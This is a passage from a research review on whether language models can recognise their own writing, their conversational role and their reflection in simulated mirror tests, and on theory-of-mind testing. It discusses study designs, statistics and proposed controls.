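In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had models write summaries and then try to identify them, and GPT-4 in particular could tell its own from those that people had written. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the overall result as "some ability", which a round of extra training could make very strong. Recognition was also associated with a preference for the model's own answers. This matters because developers often use one model to grade the answers of several, and a grader that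 recognises its own work may favour it.

In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) based their test on the security questions companies use to check a customer's identity. They asked each of ten models to write questions whose answers would let it recognise itself. They then collected answers from all ten, without saying what the answers were for, and had each model pick its own from a set of two, three or five. They discarded answers in which a model named itself or its maker.

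Some models beat chance, but others scored well below it. A model that cannot tell two answers apart should be right half the time, so a score far below 50% means it is choosing on some other basis. Weaker models tended to choose the answers of stronger ones, while stronger models chose their own. Much the same pattern appeared when Davidson and colleagues asked the models which answer they preferred, so the models were apparently picking the best answer. On a few questions, some models recognised their own answers more than 90% of the time, but those answers often contained a giveaway such as a stock opening, a refusal or unusual formatting.

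*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) reported a more complete failure. Ten models each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. Every model then read all the texts and answered whether it had written each one and which of the ten models had. About 10 to 11% of the answers to the second question were correct, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

The models' beliefs about who writes well seem to explain much of this. GPT and Claude models had written 40% of the texts, but they received 94% of the guesses on the short texts and 97.7% on the long ones. In their reasoning, the models associated these families with high quality. Only four or five of the ten models ever named themselves. GPT-4.1 named itself as the writer of every text, so its correct guesses about its own texts are not evidence that it recognised them.

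GPT-5 had a different problem. In one reasoning trace, it ruled out GPT-5 as a candidate because that model "isn't released yet". A model's training text is mostly older than the model, so it may pass over its own name because the name rarely appears there. This would be a false negative, since a model could recognise its own prose without knowing its name.

### When one text in ten is the model's own

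The yes-or-no question has its own trap, because the right answer is so rarely "yes". Suppose a model reads 1,000 texts, 100 from each of ten authors, of which it is one. If it always answers "no", it is right 900 times and has recognised nothing. Researchers therefore also report precision, the share of the model's "yes" answers that are correct, and recall, the share of its own texts that it claims. The F1 score combines them:

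F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Now suppose the model answers "yes" at random for half the texts. It claims 50 of its own 100 texts and 450 of the other 900. With 50 correct claims and 450 correct denials, its accuracy is 50%. Its precision is 50 out of 500, or 10%, and its recall is 50%. F1 is therefore 2 × 0.1 × 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.17. The table adds a model that claims everything and a model with real but imperfect recognition. The last column averages each model's accuracy on its own texts and on everyone else's.

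| How the model answers | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 90% | – | 0% | 0 | 50% |
| "Yes" at random half the time | 50% | 10% | 50% | 0.17 | 50% |
| Always "yes" | 10% | 10% | 100% | 0.18 | 50% |
| Correctly on 80% of its own texts and 80% of others' | 80% | 31% | 80% | 0.44 | 80% |

The only model here that recognises anything has a lower accuracy than the one that always answers "no". Bai and colleagues stress that most of their models fell below 90%, with averages of 82% on short texts and 72% on long ones, but accuracy below 90% is not by itself evidence of failure. The F1 scores, all below 0.30, are stronger evidence, but they need care too. Bai and colleagues treat 0.10 as the score for guessing, which is correct only if the guesser answers "yes" a tenth of the time. A model that claims every text as its own can score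 0.18. One model's accuracy on the long texts was 11.4%, close to what that strategy would produce. Balanced accuracy avoids the problem because all three ways of guessing score 50%.

### Quality, style and predictability

St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, tested up to 21 models on summaries, conversation, answers to safety-related questions and computer code, using a balanced score for single texts. They varied whether the model judged one text or a pair, and whether the texts appeared in the user role or the assistant role. Models did better with pairs than with single texts, and better when the texts were in the user role. These results explain much of the earlier disagreement. Several of the studies that found good recognition had used pairs, while Bai and colleagues had used single texts.

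Showing a model two texts and asking which one it wrote gives it more to compare, but also lets it choose the better text. St. Amand and colleagues measured each model's strength by its rating on Arena, a website where people vote between pairs of answers. Models recognized their own text almost perfectly when the other text came from a much weaker model, but did worse than chance when it came from a stronger one. When asked which text in a pair was better, they mostly made the same choices as when asked which was theirs.

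However, differences in strength accounted for only a quarter to a third of the variation in a model's accuracy. St. Amand and colleagues also estimated how accurate each model would be against an author of equal strength. With pairs in the user role, 21 of 23 estimates were above chance, 17 of them clearly. With single texts in the assistant role, every estimate was within five percentage points of chance. The study did not control for the length or correctness of the texts, so either might explain part of what remains.

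Style is harder to separate from self-recognition, because people recognise their own writing partly by its style. A model that has learned how it writes, and can use this to pick out its work, has a modest self-model. But a model could do just as well with general knowledge of how different people and models write. In the easiest version of the test, where the alternative is a human text, the model only has to tell which text came from an AI.

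The best recent evidence on style comes from Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*. They had 34 models from 11 companies write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, then asked five frontier models, without giving them a list of candidates, who had written each text. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right company for about 98% or more of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. GPT-6.1 Sol did so for only 59%. The successful models cited habits such as Claude's spaces around dashes, and GPT's curly quotes and missing Oxford commas. However, Fable 5.2 named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026.

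Nobody asked the models whether they had written the text themselves, so this is a test of recognising authorship in general. But it affects how we should interpret the earlier failures. Frontier models can now tell the main companies' writing apart, so a Claude model that knows who made it could often answer "Did you write this?" correctly by recognising Claude's style, just as it recognises Gemini's. It would often be wrong about Kimi K3's writing, which these detectors nearly always attribute to Claude. To find out whether a model has any special knowledge of its own writing, an experimenter should compare how well it identifies its texts with how well other models identify the same texts.

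Researchers can also change which writing style a model identifies as its own. St. Amand and colleagues trained three models to recognise their own text, and the improvement usually carried over to formats and kinds of text not covered in training. They then trained GPT-OSS 20B to identify the writing of a different model, Qwen 3.0 30B, as its own, and that carried over as well. When used as a judge, the retrained model ranked Qwen's answers an average of 1.14 places higher than before. As with Epstein's pigeons, success after training may not show self-recognition.

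Even without such training, a model may claim text because of its style, whether or not it wrote it. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, Asvin G. (2026) showed Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct one-sentence summaries of news articles and measured the probability it gave to having written them. This was about 0.85 to 0.88 for its own summaries and near zero for human ones. But the model was about equally confident that it had written summaries by the base model, the version without post-training. When the Instruct model wrote summaries in character, it then claimed those it had written as a librarian with an average probability of 0.89 and those it had written as a pirate with 0.05. The same weights had produced both, so the model was recognising something like the voice of an assistant.

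A model may also seem to recognise a text as its own only because it predicts the text well. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and is low when the model gives high probabilities to the tokens that come next. A model's own writing tends to have low perplexity, since the software mostly picks likely tokens. But the Declaration of Independence also tends to have low perplexity, because models have seen it many times, so a model that claimed every text it predicted well would claim the Declaration as its own.

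A related signal exists inside chat models. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had five models answer the same 20 prompts and then read one another's answers. Each model's predictions were more certain when it read its own answers than when it read any other model's. Because this was true of all five, it cannot be explained just by one model writing unusually predictable prose. The base version of Llama was no more certain when it read its chat version's answers than when it read the other models'.

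Models do not seem to judge authorship by predictability alone. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, found that this chat model could tell its own writing from human writing, while the base model could not. They think it probably learned to do this from seeing its own outputs in post-training. *Investigating the Ability of LLMs to Recognize Their Own Writing*, an account of the work, reports that perplexity would have helped the model choose between two texts, but its choices followed perplexity only weakly and inconsistently. G.'s model likewise classified famous texts as not its own, although its predictions were very certain as it read them.

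The value of perplexity as a clue also depends on whether the prompt is included when perplexity is calculated. *LLM Self-Recognition* (Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder, 2026) compared four models' summaries of BBC articles with the human-written originals. With the original prompt included, a randomly chosen model summary had lower perplexity than a randomly chosen human one between 97% and nearly 100% of the time. Without the prompt, the figure was between 32% and 52%, so perplexity was useless or even misleading. Anyone who reports a perplexity control should therefore say whether the prompt was included.

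Ardoin and colleagues use "self-recognition" in another sense. They trained a classifier on the models' activations, and it separated the models' summaries from human ones almost perfectly, with or without the prompt. This shows that the activations contain the information needed to tell the summaries apart, but not that the model uses it. *Cognitive Surgery* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found this gap between information and use in three small models. Their activations differed between their own texts and those of people or other models, yet their yes-or-no answers were right only 39 to 49% of the time on average. Zhou and colleagues raised this to between 66 and 88%, but their method inferred the author from the activations and then pushed the model towards the corresponding answer, so the recognition was mostly due to their calculation.

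### The same message in different roles

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, removed differences in quality, style and wording by keeping the text the same. They wrote 150 short, neutral descriptions without "I" or "you" and placed each one in the assistant, user and system roles of a conversation, so that only the label and any formatting that came with it differed. They ran this comparison on 25 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

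First they looked for an internal mark of the model's own role, which they call a self-index. A model processes text in a series of steps called layers, and each layer has its own activations. At each layer, Li and colleagues measured how far apart the three versions of a message were, and calculated a ratio:

R = (distance from user version to system version) ÷ (average distance from assistant version to the other two)

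R should be near 1 if the assistant role does not stand out from the user and system roles. In Qwen3.8-27B, it was already 0.26 after the first layer. A layer counted as carrying the mark if the user and system versions were the closest pair for at least 80% of the test texts. A model counted as having the mark if at least one layer beyond the first third carried it. Thirteen of the 25 models had the mark.

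Li and colleagues then asked each model whether the model itself, the user or the system had written the message. Qwen3.8-27B answered "you", meaning the model, with a probability of 0.77 for messages in the assistant role and at most 0.07 for the others. A model counted as recognising its messages if this probability was at least 0.10 higher for assistant messages than for the others, which is a fairly lenient standard. Seven models met it, and all of them had the internal mark. Six others had the mark but didn't recognise their messages, and twelve had neither. If the mark and recognition were unrelated, the probability that all seven would be among the thirteen models with the mark would be 1,716 in 480,700, or about 0.004.

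The models differ in many other ways, so this pattern cannot show that recognition depends on the mark. Li and colleagues therefore edited the activations of six of the seven models, one of them both with and without reasoning. At every layer they found the eight directions along which the assistant and user versions of a text differed most. They then made two kinds of edit:

- To remove the mark, they gave a message in the assistant role the user version's values along those directions. The rate of "you" fell to 0.07 or less in every case.
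- To install it, they gave a message in the user role the assistant version's values. Every model became more likely to claim the message, but the size of the effect varied enormously, from 9% to 126% of the original gap between the two roles.

Editing eight random directions changed the rate by at most 0.15. The edits did no general damage, since the models still reported the last number in a message and multiplied two-digit numbers with at least 93% accuracy.

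To test whether the mark guides anything besides answers about authorship, Li and colleagues set up a guessing game that never asks who wrote a message. One message says that its writer has thought of a secret number. If that message is in the assistant role, the model has the secret and should reply "Go ahead". If it is in the user role, the model should guess. Some models could not play properly even without edits, and the analysis leaves those games out. In the rest, the edits shifted the model's part in the game only in the predicted direction. The mark is therefore a self-model by the definition used here, because it is information about the model's place in the conversation and guides what the model does.

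The label does not show who wrote the text, and none of the models had written any of the 150 descriptions. When Qwen3.8-27B answers "you", it reports the label correctly even though it did not write the text. Li and colleagues say they test for the source that the conversation assigns because that is what a working chat model has to go on. They compare the label to the internal signal that lets a cricket ignore its own chirps. But the cricket's signal comes from the act of singing, while the chat model's label comes from software that can attach it to any text.

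In one model, Qwen3.8-27B, the result also depends heavily on formatting. Its chat software adds an empty reasoning block to assistant messages. When Li and colleagues left out the block with reasoning turned off, the probability of "you" fell from 0.79 to 0.10, and the mark survived in only 9 of 64 layers. They counter that installing the mark makes the model claim a user message, which has no such block. This argument is weaker than it seems, because they derived the eight directions from messages that had the block, so the edit may carry a trace of it. OpenAI's gpt-oss models give better evidence. With the extra formatting hidden, the smaller one still claimed 61% of its messages, down from 77%, and the larger one 94%, down from 97%.

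To separate authorship from labels, an experimenter should place both the model's own text and another model's text in each role. G. and Lindsey did this when they measured how certain Llama's predictions were, and found that its own text and the assistant role each added to its certainty. When a model is asked explicitly about authorship, the label may outweigh other cues. St. Amand and colleagues' models were close to chance when they judged single texts that all appeared in the assistant role.

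### Telling a model that its opponent is itself

Some experiments that mention self-recognition do not test it. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had models play a public goods game, which economists use to study cooperation. In each of 20 rounds, two players receive 10 points each and decide how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and splits it equally. The players earn the most together if both contribute everything, but each gets back only 0.8 of a point for every point it contributes, so each earns more by holding back.

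Long and Teplica told the models either that they were playing "another AI agent" or that they were playing a model with their own name. The latter claim was false in the first two studies, where GPT-4o, for example, was really playing Claude Sonnet 4. In the first study, this claim raised or lowered average contributions by up to 4.2 points per round. In the second study, Long and Teplica reworded the instructions, stopped repeating them every round and stopped asking for reasons, and no change was larger than 1.3 points.

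The models had nothing to recognise, because they were reacting to a name they had read, and they did this when the name was false. In a third study the opponents really were copies, but Long and Teplica again compared games in which they named the opponents with games in which they did not, so the difference still measures the effect of the name. To test recognition, an experimenter would pair a model sometimes with a copy of itself and sometimes with a different model, tell it nothing about its opponent, and see whether it plays differently.

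## Giving a model a simulated body and a mirror

Researchers can also give a simulated robot body to a vision-language model, which is a language model that takes images as well as text. The simulator draws what a camera on the robot would see and sends the picture to the model with a short instruction. The model replies with a move, such as "turn left". The simulator carries out the move and sends the next picture, and this repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or runs out of moves.

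Giving a model a simulated body and a mirror restores three things that text versions of the mirror test lose. The body can have a feature, such as its colour, that the model's camera sees only in the mirror. The reflection changes when the model moves. And the model has to act on what it has learned, for example by walking to an object of the same colour, so writing well about mirrors does not help it.

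Engineers had put robots in front of mirrors before, but they built those robots for the task. *BrainCog* (2022) describes three identical robots that wave their arms at random before a mirror. Each learns how its arm angles relate to what it sees, predicts how its own reflection should move, and picks the reflection that best matches the prediction. In *Robot in the mirror* (2020), Hoffmann and colleagues prepared the humanoid robot Nao for the mark test by giving it one component that learns its appearance and another that detects the mark. *Body Discovery of Embodied AI* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that sends random commands into a simulated room and tests statistically which objects respond. It found most of the objects it controlled, along with their reflections, but it did not have to distinguish the objects from the reflections. GPT-4, given the same problem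 in words, mostly replied with disclaimers or asked for more information. These robots show that matching movements is enough for some versions of the test, but their designers had already supplied the idea that something in the mirror might be the robot.

### A robot that must find out its own colour

*MIRROR on the Wall* (Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues, 2026) tested eight general-purpose models, none built for use with mirrors. Each model steered a humanoid robot through a room with three coloured cubes and had to select the cube that matched its own body. It could move forward or back, turn by 30 degrees, or finish, and it had 100 steps. It had to be standing next to a cube to select it.

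The experiment had five conditions, and each model went through 21 episodes of each. The table gives the number of successes.

| Model | Mirror | No mirror | False hint | Other robots | Cluttered room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19 | 11 | 3 | 14 | 10 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 15 | 3 | 9 | 14 | 3 |
| Gemma4 26B | 12 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Gemma4 31B | 12 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| GPT 5.1 | 11 | 4 | 11 | 8 | 5 |
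| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9 | 8 | 8 | 15 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 | 2 | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 2 | 0 | 5 | 7 | 0 |

With the mirror present, Sonnet succeeded in 90.5% of episodes, Qwen in 71.4% and Ministral in 9.5%. A model that walked to a random cube would succeed a third of the time. Each rate comes from only 21 episodes, so the 95% intervals are wide: 71 to 97% for Sonnet, 50 to 86% for Qwen and 3 to 29% for Ministral. (The margins Ziliotto and colleagues report are single standard errors, about half as wide.) Sonnet may therefore be no better than Qwen. Only Sonnet, Qwen and the Gemma models did clearly better than chance.

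Gemma4 26B had the mirror in view at some point in every episode but succeeded in only 57.1% of them. Ziliotto and colleagues conclude that such models look at the evidence but fail to extract information about themselves from it. Their supplementary figures suggest a more mundane explanation for many of the failures. Gemma4 26B named its colour correctly at some point in 19 episodes but selected a cube in only 15, and 12 of those selections were right. Ministral named the right colour in 14 episodes but selected a cube in only three. Some of the correct colours may have been lucky guesses, but both models seem to have had more trouble completing the task than reading the mirror.

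Some successes are misleading too. In five of Gemma4 31B's 12, the mirror had not come into view before the model made its choice.

**Mirror removed.** Without a mirror, the model has no evidence about which cube to select, and it is instructed to keep exploring if it is uncertain. The two Gemma models mostly did so, selecting a cube in only 11 of their 42 episodes. Sonnet selected one every time and was right in 11 of 21. Guessing would produce a score at least that high about 6% of the time, so one such score among eight models is not very surprising. Luck is a less likely explanation for Sonnet's drop from 19 successes to 11, because it would produce a difference that large only about 1.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did about equally badly with and without the mirror.

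This condition also shows how often models confabulate, which means making up missing information without intending to deceive. Ziliotto and colleagues count an episode as confabulation if the model names its colour before the mirror first comes into view, or names one in an episode where the mirror never appears. By this measure, Sonnet confabulated in all 21 episodes without a mirror and in 13 of the 21 with one. The measure is rather harsh because it counts a tentative guess the same as an invented observation. Every reply had to fill in a field for the model's identification, although "unknown" was an acceptable entry.

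Sonnet's early claims also seem to have been right more often than guessing would explain. In at least 12 of the 13 episodes the mirror appeared after the claim, but by a separate count only three of those early claims were wrong. Guessing among three colours should have made about eight of them wrong. The software may have registered the mirror later than the model could see it, or something else in the scene may have revealed the colour, which would also help to explain Sonnet's score without a mirror. The two counts may also treat blank answers differently. Anyone who reuses the benchmark should find out which explanation is correct.

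In the false-hint condition, the system prompt began with the false statement that the model was a robot of a different colour. Sonnet's successes fell from 19 to three, even though it had the mirror in view in every episode. GPT 5.1 still succeeded 11 times. I would not read Sonnet's drop as a failure to recognise itself, because developers normally use "You are a..." in the system prompt to assign a model its character, and post-training teaches models to go along with it.

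An experimenter could check this by putting a false statement in the same place, but about one of the cubes. If the model also relies on that statement over its own camera, the problem is not specific to the self.

In the condition with other robots present, between one and six of them moved around the room, some in similar or identical colours. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with 15 successes, up from nine in the easier basic condition, though the increase probably has more to do with the small sample than with the model. In principle, a model can find itself by looking for the robot that moves when it moves. But it receives one still picture at a time, with a short written record of what came before, so it can only compare the current picture with a description of earlier ones. It can also mistake another robot of the same colour for itself and still select the right cube.

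The last condition, a cluttered room, dropped the cube task and added obstacles that partly hid the reflection. The model only had to explore and observe the other robots, and it succeeded if its final reply gave its own colour. Most models gave no colour. The obstacles and the new instruction were introduced together, so it is unclear which caused the low scores.

### Steering a hand to a mark

*MirrorBench* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to Gallup's procedure. A simulated body with a mark on it stands in front of a mirror, and the model moves a hand in one of six directions at each step. The model succeeds if the hand gets close enough to the mark. The physical scenes are the same at all four levels of difficulty, but the prompt contains less information at each harder level.

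| Level | What the prompt gives the model | Best success rate of any model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | There is a mirror, and here is a template for reasoning about it | 50.0% |
| 1 | There is a mirror | 27.3% |
| 2 | No mention of a mirror | 0% |
| 3 | No mention of a mirror, or that the mark is on the model's own body | 3.0% |

People who used the same pictures and controls succeeded every time, while random moves succeeded in 1.5% of scenes overall. Of the 18 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest average success rate over the four levels, at 17.0%. The rates imply about 66 scenes per level, so the 3.0% at level 3 is two scenes. No model had any real success once the prompt no longer mentioned the mirror.

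At level 0, 67% of Sonnet 4.5's moves brought the hand closer to the mark. At level 2 only 27% did, compared with 49% for random moves. A model that was just guessing would have scored about the same as random moves, so Sonnet 4.5 was apparently heading steadily in the wrong direction. Guo and colleagues describe several models failing this way, steering towards the body in the mirror as if it were the real one.

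### Why the results differ

Differences between the tasks could explain why the success rate was 90.5% in one benchmark and 17.0% in the other. Guessing succeeds a third of the time with three cubes but almost never with a hand in open space. The hand task also requires much better control. The model gets only ten steps more than the shortest route needs, and it has to work out distances from a reflection, which reverses front and back. A model could therefore know that the mark is on its own body and still fail because it runs out of steps.

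Differences in instructions explain less of the gap. Ziliotto and colleagues told the models to use mirror evidence but gave them no reasoning template. Level 1 of MirrorBench gives models roughly the same guidance, and the best model reached 27.3% at that level.

The age of the models matters more. All 18 models in MirrorBench date from 2025 or earlier, and they don't include Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen 3.6 Plus, the two that did best at finding their own colour. Results from the two benchmarks roughly agree for the models they share, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each succeeded in 43% of episodes in the basic colour task, which is not clearly better than guessing, and they scored 9% and 1.5% respectively at level 1 of MirrorBench.

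Newer models cope better with at least some mirrors. In *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five systems control simulated robots that handle objects, with and without mirrors nearby. GPT-6 Astra completed 65.0% of its trials with no mirror, 62.5% with one upright mirror and 47.5% on a mirrored tabletop. Rex-M1 Preview's completion rate fell from 66.7% to 15.8% with a single mirror. Because a mirror is also an obstacle, Liu and colleagues repeated the trials for two of the systems with non-reflective panels of the same shape, a control much like a sham mark. When they compared two mirrors with two panels, 67 trials failed only with the mirrors and five failed only with the panels.

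A model that fails a mirror self-recognition test may simply be bad at reading mirrors. *When Depth Lies* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested that skill without involving self-recognition. It asked models about photographs of ordinary scenes with mirrors, for example whether an object was visible directly or only as a reflection. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best model, answered 40.1% of the questions correctly, against 85 to 91% for people. The obvious control, which neither benchmark includes, is to put the hidden colour on a box behind the robot instead of on the robot and see whether the model can find it.

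Poor understanding of the surroundings can also hide an ability, even in current models. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested the five latest generally available Claude models on the same scenarios in writing and in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in writing, but as robots they often failed to understand where they were or what was around them.

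### Being told to look in the mirror

Gallup gave his chimpanzees a mirror and no instructions. The models in the colour task were told at every step to identify their own body colour "using mirror evidence". From this instruction, a model learns that there is a mirror, that it can show the model's body, and which feature to look for. A model that has read about mirrors then has to spot the right figure, read off its colour and walk to a cube. It doesn't have to discover that the figure is itself, which is what the mark test was meant to detect.

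Even so, Sonnet 4.6 obtained information about its own body and used it to decide where to go, so by the definition used here it had a self-model, at least for the length of an episode. The closest animal comparison is with the monkeys that passed after weeks of training, except that the model's preparation was reading. Where the knowledge came from matters to a psychologist comparing the model with an untrained chimpanzee, but not to an engineer who wants a robot to check itself for damage.

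Level 3 of MirrorBench removes most of the hints but still gives the model a mark to reach. The cluttered room comes closer to testing unprompted mirror use. Without being asked to find its colour there, Sonnet 4.6 gave the right one in 10 of 21 episodes, whereas guessing among ten colours would give about two. The 95% interval, from 28 to 68%, is well above the 10% expected from guessing. This is better evidence of spontaneous recognition than the 90.5% figure, but the prompt described the room as "mirrored" and every reply had to include the identification field. Sonnet entered the right colour only in its final reply, so that field may have prompted the answer.

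A better test would give the model an ordinary job, such as carrying parcels to another room, and mention neither mirrors nor its body. The experimenter could fix a pole to the robot's back that is too tall for the nearer of two doors and that the model can see only in a mirror along the way. The model would pass if it used the farther, taller door more often when it could see the pole in the mirror than when the mirror was covered, but not when the mirror showed another robot with a pole. Unlike a spot of colour, the pole would give the model a reason to act, because it gets in the way. The model would still have read about mirrors, but it would have to apply that knowledge to itself without being asked.

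## Testing whether a model tracks what others believe

A false-belief task tests understanding of someone else's mind, so it belongs in a study of self-models only if understanding other minds is related to understanding one's own. Some theorists think the two are nearly the same skill. The psychologist Alison Gopnik argued that children develop a theory of how minds work and apply it to themselves as well as to other people. The philosopher Peter Carruthers holds that adults, too, learn what they think largely by interpreting their own behavior, feelings and inner speech.

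In a well-known 1988 experiment, Gopnik and Janet Astington showed children a sweet box that turned out to hold pencils. Many three-year-olds said that another child, seeing the closed box, would think it held pencils. They also said they had expected pencils themselves, although they had said "sweets" a minute earlier. In 2001 Henry Wellman and colleagues combined 178 studies and found that children do about equally well on questions about their own past beliefs and about other people's beliefs.

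Other philosophers think self-knowledge works differently. Alvin Goldman argued that we know our own current states directly and understand other people by imagining ourselves in their place. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich proposed a separate mechanism that registers what one believes, so a person can know that they think it is Tuesday without watching their own behaviour. This view can also explain the sweet box result, because a mechanism that registers current beliefs would not register one the child has already given up.

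For language models, the second view is the safer working assumption. A model's training data contains a great deal about what people believe and almost nothing about the model's own activations, so it could be good at tracking other people's beliefs and very bad at tracking its own states. Researchers therefore need a separate test, such as the behaviour-based one in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026), to find out whether a model that passes a false-belief task can apply the same skill to itself.

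### Maxi and his controls

In 1983 Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the story of Maxi, whose mother moves his chocolate from the blue cupboard to the green one while he is out. They asked children where Maxi would look for it. None of the three- and four-year-olds chose the blue cupboard in both stories they heard, while 86% of those aged six to nine did.

Psychologists call this an unexpected-transfer task, and the sweet box an unexpected-contents task. A child who says "green" may have lost track of the story, so the experimenter also asks where the chocolate really is and where Maxi first put it. If the child answers both correctly and still says "green", the mistake isn't due to memory.

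A child could also get the right answer by always naming the first place in the story. In the true-belief version, Maxi watches his mother move the chocolate before he goes out, so the right answer is "green" and a child who does this will get it wrong.

In 2010 William Fabricius and colleagues reported that many four- and five-year-olds who pass the false-belief version fail the true-belief control. They seem to reason that Maxi can't see the chocolate, so he doesn't know where it is and will look in the wrong place. Other psychologists think the children are only puzzled that an adult would ask something so obvious. Either way, passing only the false-belief version is weak evidence that a child understands beliefs.

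### Infants and apes

In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon tested 15-month-old infants without asking them a question. The infants watched a woman hide a toy slice of watermelon in one of two boxes. In some versions, the toy then moved to the other box while she could not see it. In those versions, the infants looked longer when she reached into the box that held the toy than when she reached into the box where she had left it. Infants tend to look longer at what they don't expect, so they had apparently expected her to act on her false belief, years before children can pass the Maxi task.

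Some laboratories that repeated versions of the looking-time task found the effect and others did not. A related method measures where people look in anticipation of the character's action. In 2018 Louisa Kulke and colleagues used the original materials to try to replicate four influential tasks that rely on this method. Only one replicated reliably, and it stopped doing so once they removed its confounds. Baillargeon and others replied that many failed replications had changed important details of the procedure. The infant results are now too uncertain to serve as a standard for anything else.

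In 2016, Christopher Krupenye and colleagues used anticipatory looking to test chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. The apes watched films in which a person in an ape suit hid from a man by going into one of two haystacks. While the man was away, the costumed figure left the haystack and eventually ran off. The man then came back with a stick. An eye tracker showed that the apes tended to look first at the haystack where the man wrongly believed the figure to be. Because the figure had left the scene, they could not have been looking at its real position.

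### Reading behaviour, or reading minds

None of these experiments shows that the subject thinks about beliefs. Perner and Ted Ruffman pointed out in 2005 that an infant might instead rely on a rule such as "people look for things where they last saw them". The rule involves only seeing and searching, which anyone can observe. It predicts the same looks as an understanding of belief, so a larger sample or a better eye tracker will not distinguish the two explanations.

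In 1998, Cecilia Heyes proposed a way to separate them, which Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk later developed. The subject tries on two pairs of goggles, one see-through and one opaque, that look the same from the outside except for, say, the colour of their rims. The subject then watches someone else put on a pair. It has never seen how others behave in these goggles, so it can't have learned a rule from watching them. To predict what the wearer will do, it has to draw on what it could see when it wore the goggles itself.

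In 2011, Atsushi Senju and colleagues gave some 18-month-olds a blindfold that blocked their view and others a trick blindfold that they could see through. All the infants then watched someone remove a toy from its box while another person wore a blindfold. Only the infants whose own blindfold had blocked their view looked to where the blindfolded person would wrongly expect the toy to be. In 2019, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues got a similar result with apes, using a screen that looked solid from a distance but that some of the apes had learned they could see through.

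The goggles test is the belief task most closely connected to self-models, because the infant uses its own experience to predict what someone else will do. This holds even if, as a sceptic could still argue, the infant learned something about actions, such as "with this on, I can't find things", and extended that to other people.

This kind of test is more necessary for a language model than for an infant, because the model's training data contains many accounts of people looking for their keys where they left them and of what people can see through glass, curtains and blindfolds. An experimenter would have to replace the goggles with something invented that does not appear in the training data. For example, the model could exchange messages through two channels with made-up names, one of which silently drops attachments. After the model learned this from its own failed attempts, the experimenter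 would tell it that someone had sent a colleague a file through the faulty channel, and see whether it acts as if the colleague has the file.

### The first results with language models

Researchers usually call the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend "theory of mind". In 2023 Michal Kosinski proposed that this ability might have emerged unintentionally in language models. For the final version of his study, published in 2024, he tested 11 models on 40 unexpected-transfer and unexpected-contents tasks. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, note that a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the tasks from scratch, so the models could not have memorised them.

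Each task consisted of a false-belief story, three true-belief controls and reversed versions of all four. To solve a task, a model had to get all eight stories right. If each story had one question with two possible answers, a model that guessed would solve one task in 256. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children. Kosinski concluded that either models had acquired something like theory of mind or the tasks had never measured it in people.

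Tomer Ullman replied in 2023 with altered stories. In the standard version, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and cannot see inside. In one of Ullman's versions, the bag is transparent, so Sam can see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 answered that she believed the bag held chocolate. In another, a trusted friend tells Sam what is in the bag. Ullman thought such failures should outweigh successes, because a model that understood beliefs would not fail because of a change that people find trivial.

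Some of these errors may come from how the models understand the transparent bag. Keller and Eisenmann describe a 2025 study by Pi and colleagues, who found that many of the errors disappear once the story explains that a person looking at the bag can see what is inside. With that explanation, the models could represent Sam's belief. Without it, they had not worked out that she could see the popcorn, a gap in their knowledge about bags that still matters in practice.

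James Strachan and colleagues (2024) compared models with about 1,900 people on five kinds of test: false beliefs, irony, hints, misleading or puzzling stories, and faux pas, where someone says something hurtful without knowing it. GPT-4 matched or beat people on most tests but did badly on faux pas. When asked whether the speaker had known, it tended to reply that there was not enough information. It did much better when asked whether the speaker more likely knew or didn't know, so it had apparently made the inference but not committed to an answer. Llama 2 scored higher than people on faux pas, but only because it tended to say that speakers did not know, whatever the story.

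### Same answers or same computation

Strachan's group also gave people altered false-belief stories, and people did worse on them too. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, take this as a warning about the whole approach, including Ullman's own. (The models did worse than the people, so the alterations still revealed a difference.)

They argue that researchers disagree about the results because some ask whether a model gives the same answers as people, while others ask whether it reaches them by the same kind of computation. A lookup table, for example, can give correct products without multiplying. Most of the positive results show that a model's answers match people's, and most of the negative ones use altered stories to argue that the computation differs, so both can be correct.

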